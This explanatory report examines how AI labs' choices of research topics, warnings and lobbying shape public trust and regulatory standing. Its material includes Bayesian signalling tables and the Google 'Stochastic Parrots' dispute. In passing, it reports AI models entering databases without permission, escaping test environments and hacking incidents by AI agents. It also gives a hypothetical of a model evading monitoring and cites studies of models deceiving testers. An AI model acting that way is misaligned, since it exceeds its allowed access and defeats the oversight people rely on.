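# How an AI lab's research priorities affect its public credibility and regulatory standing

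## Labs, their research and the people who judge them

Companies that build artificial intelligence also study its dangers, and the public can see which dangers they choose to study. Some of this research deals with harm that people already suffer, such as biased decisions or lost privacy. Some deals with possibilities that nobody can yet observe, such as AI causing human extinction or AI models having experiences that deserve moral concern. Outsiders disagree about what the more speculative work reveals about a company, and whether it should make the public, critics and governments trust the company more or less.

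In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems were dangerous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published on ABC News, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain and suggested that the answer might lie in the coming US midterm elections and planned share sales. The blogger Scott Alexander rejected such readings in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), partly because many of the same executives had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Reactions also differ by audience. Fortune (2026) credited Anthropic's emphasis on safety with reassuring corporate buyers, while the wider public remained deeply sceptical of AI. No known study directly measures how taking up safety research affects trust in a company.

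### How a lab's priorities become visible

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" one also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill shortly before it became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subject.

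A lab's research priorities are the subjects it visibly staffs, funds and publishes on. Outsiders rarely see a lab's budget, so they infer its priorities from public evidence, and papers are the easiest evidence to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety. It also listed two approaches on which the three labs had published nothing.

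In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Work on safety or reliability made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend) and on testing models before release. About 4% of their papers touched areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Strauss and colleagues concluded that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias. However, their charts leave out any category with fewer than ten papers, so the companies may still publish a little on bias.

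Counts like these depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers and gave each paper one label, so a paper on both discrimination and loss of control counted as either ethics or safety. By that method, the share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook the share on ethics. Academics wrote many of these papers, so the trend describes the field more than any one lab's agenda. Paper counts also miss research that labs don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

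Labs also publish a report with each major new model, usually called a "system card" or "model card", on what their testers tried and found. SB 53 made part of this compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. A lab's choice of tests reflects its priorities. Silva and Oduro observed that most company frameworks set triggers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's were exceptions.

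Staffing is harder to follow. *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, an article on the news site Transformer, revealed that the company had hired its first full-time researcher on the welfare of AI systems. Sometimes a lab announces its plans itself, as Anthropic (2026) did when it listed four research areas for a new institute: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to develop AI. Dropped priorities are harder to trace. In a May 2026 note on its public list of safety goals, Anthropic said it had removed an item on data retention after deciding not to set a new goal, and promised a larger project on the same subject. Few labs publish such notes, and a team that closes without one may go unnoticed for months.

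Executives' statements reach far more people than their labs' research does, and may not match what their staff are studying. In August 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's dislike of AI and blamed "a crisis of trust" decades in the making (quoted in Willison, 2026). His claim bears directly on the question this report addresses, and he has a large stake in the answer.

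### Speculative issues and present-day harms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

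Model welfare is the study of whether AI models have interests or experiences that matter morally. A researcher might ask whether a model shows signs of distress, and what easy precautions would make sense if it did. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) announced a programme on such questions and stressed that scientists have no consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious.

Present-day harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and lost work. Silva and Oduro cite the well-documented case of a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

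Existential risk and model welfare count here as speculative issues because nobody can yet observe whether they are real or how large they are. The label is not a judgment of their merit, and it can change as evidence appears. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), pointed out that some risks which were hypothetical a year earlier had become documented, since AI models had found unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Extinction remains unobserved, but models have broken out of their test environments.

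Two research communities study these subjects. The AI ethics community works mainly on present-day harms and corporate power, while the AI safety community works mainly on preventing loss of control and catastrophe. Many people belong to neither and some belong to both, but the two communities often interpret the same lab announcement in opposite ways.

### Credibility, trust, reputation and regulatory standing

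Credibility is how far an audience believes what a lab says and the motives it gives. Trust also involves accepting risk. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. A hospital that hands patient records to a lab's model trusts the lab in this sense, while someone who only believes the lab's blog post has risked nothing. According to *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), much of the later literature divides trustworthiness into ability (whether the other party is competent), benevolence (whether it means you well) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles).

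Reputation is what an audience expects of a lab because of its past behaviour. Regulatory standing is how governments treat a lab: its access to officials, its influence on rules, the contracts it wins and the restrictions it faces.

People can believe that an AI lab's leader is sincere and still not want to depend on that leader. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new AI rules. Baker also said he did not want a few humans in control of intelligence.

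Surveys can blur the distinction between trust in a lab's motives and trust in its ability to control its models. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured trust in the AI industry by averaging three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions were how far people trust AI companies, whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. For the last two, "no" scored 1, "not sure" 4 and "yes" 7. Suppose a reader who is unsure about everything, and so averages 4, is persuaded by a lab's research on loss of control that the lab means well but cannot control its models. If the reader's general trust stays at 4, the new average is (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4, which hides both changes of opinion.

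A lab's research decisions can raise its credibility with some experts and lower it with others, and can give it more influence over regulation while exposing it to new restrictions. In an invented example, a company called Larkfield publishes a careful study in which its own model evades monitoring during tests, and closes its small bias team the same month. Safety researchers replicate the result and credit Larkfield with candour. Academics who used to work with the bias team stop believing the company's claim to care about everyone affected by AI. A federal agency invites Larkfield to help write testing standards. A state senator drafts a bill to bar the model from hospitals because the senator trusts the company's findings.

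### What each audience can observe

Researchers who study trust often record whose trust they are studying. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, used an annotation guide that listed users, academics, the general public, journalists, business leaders and AI ethicists among the possible holders of trust. The guide had no category for legislators or regulators, and it did not distinguish trust in a chatbot from trust in the company behind it. Such data can be very useful for studying users but is of little use for assessing a lab's regulatory standing.

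The public learns about a lab mainly through its products, news reports and what its executives say. Few people read its research papers. In a survey Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is built and used. Users see firsthand how a model behaves, including its errors and refusals. Corporate buyers can also run trials and negotiate terms before they commit.

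Academic critics read the papers and can query the public models. But according to Strauss and colleagues, outside scholars lack logs of users' conversations, internal reports of safety incidents, the data used for the final stages of training, and the results of private tests. Without these, they can seldom check a lab's claims about its deployed products.

Safety researchers often have closer contact with the labs. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that labs in many cases had not applied their safeguards to models they run internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). But close contact can make researchers less independent. Olson described complaints that safety organisations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models, and that METR, a group that evaluates models,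 has too many ties to Anthropic to be a neutral judge.

Executive agencies can see more than legislators, who work from published documents, hearings and meetings with lobbyists. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, roughly every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these filings under the state's records law, and legislators will receive only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates some companies' models.

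Even an agency sees only what the law requires a company to send. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the statute did not cover the 2026 intrusion by an OpenAI system. Before passing the law, lawmakers had narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### Why a change in trust rarely has one cause

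These audiences hear about a lab's research alongside its leaders' statements, its lobbying and its conduct. In September 2026, news of all four came within weeks. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and called for a pause in development. Amodei published an essay proposing new rules. Four leading American labs endorsed a possible pause after a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents, while Anthropic prepared what many investors expected to be the largest share listing in history. If a poll a month later had shown that trust in Anthropic had fallen, nobody could have said which of these was responsible, though Anthropic's published research would have been an unlikely first guess.

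The critics quoted that month were mostly reacting to lobbying and public debate rather than to papers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed lobbying for oversight as regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again displacing risks that exist today, such as the use of AI in weapons. This is a version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk draws concern away from present-day harms, and it concerns what people talk about more than what labs study. Some of Olson's critics did fault the research itself as thin and too preoccupied with the end of the world. That charge is close to an accusation of safetywashing, or presenting ordinary or commercial work as a contribution to safety in order to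 look responsible.

A lab's lobbying and research can also support the same cause, which makes their effects on its reputation even harder to separate. Anthropic publishes research on catastrophic risk, and the committee's analysis listed it as a supporter of SB 53, a bill about catastrophic risk that several technology trade groups opposed. A legislator who thought better of Anthropic afterwards may have admired its research or simply welcomed its support for the bill.

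A lab that already faces suspicion has a reason to publish more safety work, so research that seems to cause distrust may be a response to it. Rapid progress in AI could also increase both safety research and public fear without either affecting the other. There are too few frontier labs for a statistical comparison to hold everything else equal.

Each kind of evidence avoids some of these obstacles. Theory can show when a sceptic should change their mind, for instance in response to a costly signal, an act that an insincere lab would be unlikely to copy because it is expensive. Records of past disputes contain the objections of well-informed critics in their own words, though such critics are few and often committed to a side. Studies of news coverage show what the public had a chance to hear, but not whether anyone believed it.

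Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can randomly assign people to read a warning or not. But reading a paragraph in an online survey is a poor substitute for watching a company for years. Opinion polls cover whole populations over long periods, but they don't show why opinion changed. A lab's standing with governments can be seen in contracts, access and restrictions, but there are few cases and officials have many motives.

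Audits of conduct compare what a lab promised with what it did, which helps show whether the lab deserves trust. For now, auditors rely heavily on documents the labs write themselves. In November 2026, the Governor of California backed a proposal to require independent testing at every stage of a model's training and release, and to let the state order a shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

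## Why visible research might raise or lower trust

Most arguments on this subject start from the awkward fact that a frontier lab earns its money from the product it calls dangerous. Defenders of the labs think this makes the labs' warnings more believable, while critics think it makes them suspect. Both sides rely on assumptions about what an audience can see of a lab's costs and motives, and evidence could prove them wrong.

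### Candour about one's own product

On 15 August 2026, Amodei replied on social media to people who blamed his warnings for the public's dislike of AI, some of whom wanted Anthropic to run cheerful advertising instead. In the passage quoted by Willison, he answered that most people now see the promise of an AI cure for cancer as deception, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on such promises. Ma (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he thought companies should meanwhile be honest about the risks, since for public trust honesty is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them.

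The claim that honesty does no harm is easier to defend than the claim that it helps. If people have distrusted companies and governments for decades, as Amodei believes, they already expect deception, and a lab gains nothing by reassuring them. He added that people "instinctively understand" that the risks are real, so a lab that avoids the subject seems to be hiding something. This is plausible for cyberattacks or lost jobs but less so for model welfare. Fewer people worry that a chatbot might suffer, so a lab that never mentioned the possibility would not look evasive.

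If the argument is right, people who already worry about AI will trust a lab that discusses the dangers at least as much as one that keeps quiet. One investor's remark suggests otherwise. In a post archived by the newsletter The Code, Gavin Baker thanked someone for correcting a damaging story and said that "multiple very serious people" in Silicon Valley had believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. He thought years of warnings had made people readier to believe bad things about Amodei's company.

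People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person who makes it, and American courts admit some hearsay on that ground. A lab that publishes a study of its own model deceiving its testers presumably thinks the result is true, because the study gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against the lab. Alexander's point that many of the warnings predate the companies also suggests that the warnings are sincere, though it explains less well why a company keeps issuing them once it has something to sell.

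The argument that a lab's warnings are credible because they go against its interests fails for anyone who thinks warnings are good for business. For them, a warning is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an honest lab is more likely than a cynical one to issue it.

### The arithmetic of a warning

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a lab is sincere, meaning that it would work on safety even if nobody were watching. Suppose also that sincere labs publish warnings with probability 0.8. Insincere labs warn with some other probability, *q*. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a lab which has warned is sincere:

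(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *q*)

If insincere labs warn with probability 0.6, a warning raises the listener's probability that the lab is sincere only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.66, or 0.36. If they warn with probability 0.1, it rises to 0.24 / 0.31, or 0.77, and a sceptical listener should now think the lab is probably sincere. The same method shows what the listener should conclude when a lab stays silent.

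| Chance that an insincere lab warns | Belief that the lab is sincere, after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The last two rows matter for the critics' case. A warning lowers a listener's belief in a lab's sincerity only if the listener thinks cynical labs warn more often than sincere ones. Someone who thinks all labs warn equally often should not change their opinion because of a warning.

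An insincere lab will not issue a warning if it expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose a warning earns a lab 10 units of publicity and goodwill, and a sincere lab also values warning the public at 15 units. If a lab would lose 5 units in sales and legal exposure by issuing the warning, both kinds of lab will issue it. If the loss is 20 units, only the sincere lab will, and the warning becomes a costly signal. If the loss is 30 units, neither will. A warning therefore distinguishes the two kinds of lab only when the loss is between 10 and 25 units, and a sincere lab may stay silent simply because the loss would be too great.

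Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described four ways a signal can carry a cost. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities. Instalment costs come later, as when a developer agrees to ongoing verification. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect.

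Much of what a lab publishes on safety falls into that last class, because research on why a model misbehaves also helps the lab fix and sell the model. Outsiders who know this will give the research less weight. CSET wrote mainly for governments and cautioned that companies may not see costs as governments do.

If the signalling argument is right, people who learn what a piece of research cost a lab will trust the lab more than people who learn only its findings. If the two groups trust it equally, either the cost was too small to matter or they are judging the lab by something else.

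### Why research on distant problems looks cheap

Outsiders can easily see the press coverage and new recruits that a lab's paper on loss of control attracts, but not what the lab gave up or risked to publish it. The researchers might otherwise have worked on a product, and the computing time might have gone to paying customers. The results may also help competitors or come up in a lawsuit years later.

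A lab is harder to hold to account when its research concerns distant risks rather than current products. If a study shows that a lab's model gives biased hiring advice, customers can cancel contracts and rejected applicants can sue, so the damage is public. A study of how some later model might resist shutdown gives nobody grounds to sue, and there is no date by which the lab will turn out to have been right or wrong. A commitment constrains a company only if somebody can catch the company breaking it, which is hard when the danger is ten years away.

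A lab can lose much of the credit for a warning if readers can't see what it sacrificed to issue it. Suppose the warning required a large sacrifice, so that an insincere lab would have issued it with probability 0.1. A reader who can't see the sacrifice is 90% sure that it was small, and that an insincere lab would have issued the warning with probability 0.6. Averaging over both possibilities gives a probability of 0.55, so the reader's belief in the lab's sincerity rises from 0.3 to only 0.38. If the reader had known the size of the sacrifice, that belief would have risen to 0.77.

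A lab can narrow this gap if someone else confirms what it lost. According to The Next Web, in early 2026 Anthropic became the first American company to be labelled a supply chain risk by the Pentagon, after it refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label was public, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word that the refusal had harmed it. But the refusal was a decision about customers, and it is weak evidence of whether the company's research on extinction or model welfare is sincere.

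The Next Web describes a more ambiguous case. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for public release and restricted it to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners. The company gave up sales, which looks like a cost, but it also told the public that it had built something extraordinary.

### Warnings as advertising

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the second view, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had his own reasons to say so, but critics with no commercial interest have made the same argument for years.

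The best-known argument that warnings can promote a technology comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. He uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about how powerful a technology is and merely calls the power frightening. Vice, introducing an interview with Vinsel about AI, admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of such criticism. Vinsel was thinking first of critics, and *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, reports his later complaint that they would rather study the latest hyped technology than the ones already doing harm. When a lab issues the warning, it is both critic and seller, and a customer who hears that a model could endanger civilisation may conclude that it is capable enough for routine work such as accounting.

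In the calculation, a cynical lab gains more from warnings than it loses, so cynical labs warn at least as often as sincere ones. After a warning, people who accept this should be more impressed by the lab's technology but no more convinced of its good faith. If they think cynical labs warn more often than sincere ones, they should trust the lab less.

If labs' warnings are advertising, labs should warn most when they most need buyers. Their recent behaviour only partly fits this. Ma reported that Amodei, who had once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, had softened his message, and that Altman had changed his tone too, as both companies prepared to sell shares. That counts against the advertising theory, at least for warnings about jobs. But in September, with the share sales still ahead, both men again warned that their systems were dangerous. Perhaps investors find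 dangerous systems more attractive than mass unemployment, in which case the theory could still hold for warnings about danger. The theory would be wrong if clients and investors reliably pulled back after a lab published alarming research about its own models.

### Distraction, and the comparison with tobacco

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, published the fullest recent statement of the distraction hypothesis, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). The article opens with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Kayser-Bril wrote that other industries copied them, and that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube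 still argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

He said that AI executives are doing something new by directing attention to enormous harms that have not happened. This, he argued, makes the harms that have happened seem small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them. He observed that even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers.

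Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. Politicians were then discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and, moments later, praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thought it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they had conspired.

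The sequence fits his explanation, but it also fits others. European governments had strong economic reasons to loosen the Act, and companies argued for this mostly in economic terms. Birhane, Angius and colleagues coded 100 news articles about AI regulation for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and found 49 that contained a narrative justifying industry influence. They grouped these narratives into 11 types, of which the most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. None of the 11 concerned existential risk, although the sample included 26 Reuters articles from the months around the first global AI summit and the final negotiations over the Act.

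This is awkward for Kayser-Bril, since Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry who think it uses the tobacco companies' methods. But it doesn't refute him, because their evidence is limited. Three quarters of the articles they studied came from a single news agency, and two coders working independently gave identical labels to only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. A story about extinction might also influence policy earlier, by shaping which topics officials discuss at all, so that nobody would need to cite it as a reason for weak rules.

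Researchers have since tested the distraction hypothesis in experiments, but the hypothesis is also often presented as a reason for people to distrust labs, which it can be only if they notice the distraction. The hypothesis therefore predicts distrust among people who study discrimination or surveillance, some of whom made the charge years before AlgorithmWatch did, and possibly greater trust among the officials whose attention has shifted. Evidence that both groups reacted in the same way would count against this prediction.

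### Research as a route to influence

Critics who fear regulatory capture worry about what a lab gets from government once officials believe its warnings. In the classic model, established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers can't afford to comply. David Sacks made this kind of charge when he said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, explains why fear makes capture easier. Anxious voters press lawmakers to act quickly, lawmakers know that they don't understand the technology, and the people best placed to explain it work for the companies. A lab with a large safety team is then a natural adviser.

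For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included present and former congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers counted a policy as capture only if it harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good law would not count.

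The answers do not fit the classic model well. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One of them said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured yet.

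The interviews support the broader worry that companies decide what officials talk about. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other, and the capture of academic research in 10. Experts said some companies argued that regulation would mean losing a race with China, while others promoted their own safety policies. One expert thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially set" the agenda for regulation. Another interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that attention to text and image generators let police and military uses go ignored. Published research can shape the agenda in any of these ways. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws, so the findings describe expert opinion in early 2024 and may not hold now.

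In his August post, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture. He conceded that power over AI tends to concentrate, but attributed this to bigger models performing better rather than to regulation. He said that Anthropic had favoured policies that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 partly supports this claim, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. In a separate essay, he wrote that Anthropic had also backed the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, and argued that the risks now justified binding rules that go beyond disclosure.

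He also has some historical support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though it opposes a central AI regulator, finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. Companies can also have honest commercial reasons to want rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak standard that binds only the specialist can reduce safety, while suitable standards that bind both let each rely on the other's effort and improve both safety and performance. A lab in that position would ask to be regulated without wishing to crush a competitor.

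A less flattering explanation also fits SB 53. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies like laws that turn their existing practices into requirements, because compliance costs them little while competitors must catch up. Anthropic had published a safety policy two years before California required one. Steady support for laws that imposed new and serious burdens on the lab itself would count against regulatory capture. The case for capture would be much stronger if the lab praised regulation in general but worked to soften each bill that would bind it.

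### Safety work that measures something else

Safetywashing is the charge that outsiders can come closest to checking without knowing a lab's motives. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities and the computing power used to train them, and finds that many of the safety scores rose with both. A lab can show progress on such a benchmark simply by building a bigger model, which it would have done anyway. The paper proposes counting work as safety research only if its results can be separated from general improvement.

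Deepak P. (2024) argues more broadly in *AI Safety* that the language of safety can give exploitative systems a respectable "veneer". Birhane and colleagues list a similar practice they call ethics washing, in which companies pose as guardians of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful to support the claim. These criticisms are harder to test because people disagree about what counts as meaningful.

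If the charge is right, trust should fall first among researchers who can tell a safety result from a capability result, and later, if at all, among readers of news reports. A lab can answer the charge by publishing safety work that does not make its model more capable, or that leads it to delay or limit a product. Research on model welfare is unlikely to raise benchmark scores, so it mostly escapes the narrow charge, but a critic can still call it a way to look conscientious while giving up little.

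### Which arguments can be true together

The costly-signal argument implies that a warning hurts the lab more than it helps, while the advertising argument implies the opposite about the same warning. Each can still be right about a different audience. For example, news that a model has escaped its test environment may excite an investor and put off a hospital.

Critics also disagree about how talk of extinction affects regulation. Kayser-Bril thinks it helps companies avoid rules, while Sacks thinks it helps Anthropic obtain them. One warning can't lead to both too little regulation and too much. The laws that follow a warning, and the companies they burden most, are therefore better evidence of its effect than the warning itself.

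Distraction and capture differ from the other charges because neither requires bad faith. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies don't need to pay researchers to change their views, because they can support people who already sincerely hold views that suit them. A lab's staff may believe what they publish about extinction and still crowd other subjects out of a hearing. Proof that Anthropic or OpenAI was sincere would refute the claim that its warnings are only marketing, but an official deciding how much weight to give the lab's advice would still need to know who else had been consulted.

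## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Most people who accuse AI labs of using distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones belong to the AI ethics community or work close to it. In years of argument with the AI safety community, they have documented what makes them believe or disbelieve a company. Some objected to the subject a company or institute chose, while others cared more about whom it excluded or who funded it.

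### Separate origins

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of their worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Its first author was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The field also drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. Many effective altruists consider preventing human extinction among their highest priorities.

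AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and its researchers mostly examine systems that companies and governments already use. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 paper *Gender Shades* found that commercial face-analysis software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Gebru also helped found the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met that year.

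When an AI system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the goal served. Ethics researchers criticize the safety field as a distraction, and engineers on the safety side complain that calls for justice or inclusion often give them nothing they can build into a model.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The fields overlap more than that figure suggests, because 51% of those authors had used both fields' keywords somewhere in their work. The sample omits preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of their safety research.

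### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a well-regarded ethics team at Google. That year Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of building ever larger language models. They warned that such models could disproportionately harm marginalised groups, and they doubted that high benchmark scores showed real progress in understanding language. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

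Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or take her name off it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that she had not followed company policy in submitting it and that it ignored too much relevant research, BloombergQuint reported. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had fired her over an email to colleagues. Google said that it had accepted her resignation after she set conditions for staying. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell, who had criticised it publicly since Gebru left. Google said it did so because she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data from its network, according to Fortune (2021).

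Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google research grant in late November 2020. He told CNN, in a report published by KTVZ as *Google wants to give researchers money*, that he applied because he thought the company was building a strong ethics team that might come to lead the industry. In March 2021 Google offered him an unrestricted $60,000 grant, but he turned it down in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell over the company's treatment of them. Google said it had made more than 6,500 such grants in 15 years and that nobody had refused one before.

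Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed a protest against Gebru's removal. Buolamwini told the press that the removal "severely undermines Google's credibility" in supporting ethics research (Fortune, 2020). The anger spread beyond the ethics community. Vijay Chidambaram, who studies storage systems at the University of Texas at Austin, had received $30,000 from Google in 2018 and said he could no longer accept its money.

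In May 2021 three groups that support under-represented researchers ended their sponsorship deals with Google. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) accused it of "undermining both inclusion and critical research". Queer in AI had received $20,000 from Google in the previous year and Widening NLP $15,000, according to The Next Web (2021), and none of the three had ever rejected a corporate sponsor before. They also condemned the dismissal of another employee, April Christina Curley, as a step backward in recruiting Black engineers, so part of their complaint did not depend on the dispute over a paper.

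These critics wanted Google's ethics team to continue its research and to be free to criticise the company's own products. Dean seems to have understood the problem differently. He told staff that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI. But Stark had said he would consider working with Google again once its leaders had reflected on their decision and addressed the harm, conditions that more papers would not have met. Dean later conceded that the firings had caused a "reputational hit", The Verge reported.

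The loss of trust was real but limited. The grants and sponsorships were trivial sums for Google, and the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is much larger than FAccT, said it was still open to the company's sponsorship that year.

### Who pays for ethics research

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference a little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run the conference's sponsorship, told VentureBeat that keeping Google as a sponsor would not be in the community's best interests. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, remained a sponsor.

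*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) records that the conference's steering committee voted in 2022 to reject sponsorship from Google and Meta. DeepMind gave $75,000 that year, about a fifth of all sponsorship, and companies together supplied 71%. Without sponsors, registration fees would have fallen almost $200,000 short of essential costs. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that the committee might reject only companies that had recently been in the news, while accepting others much like them. A quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference. Barocas, who worked for Microsoft Research, declared his own conflict of interest. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* still requires committee approval of sponsors and states that taking an organisation's money does not imply endorsing its actions.

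Some ethics researchers thought that corporate involvement had compromised their own field. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argued that technology companies took part in the conference to certify their own commitment to ethics. Their main example was a 2021 audit of hiring software from Pymetrics. The company helped pay for the audit and set its criteria, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. In exchange, the academics saw source code that outsiders normally don't see.

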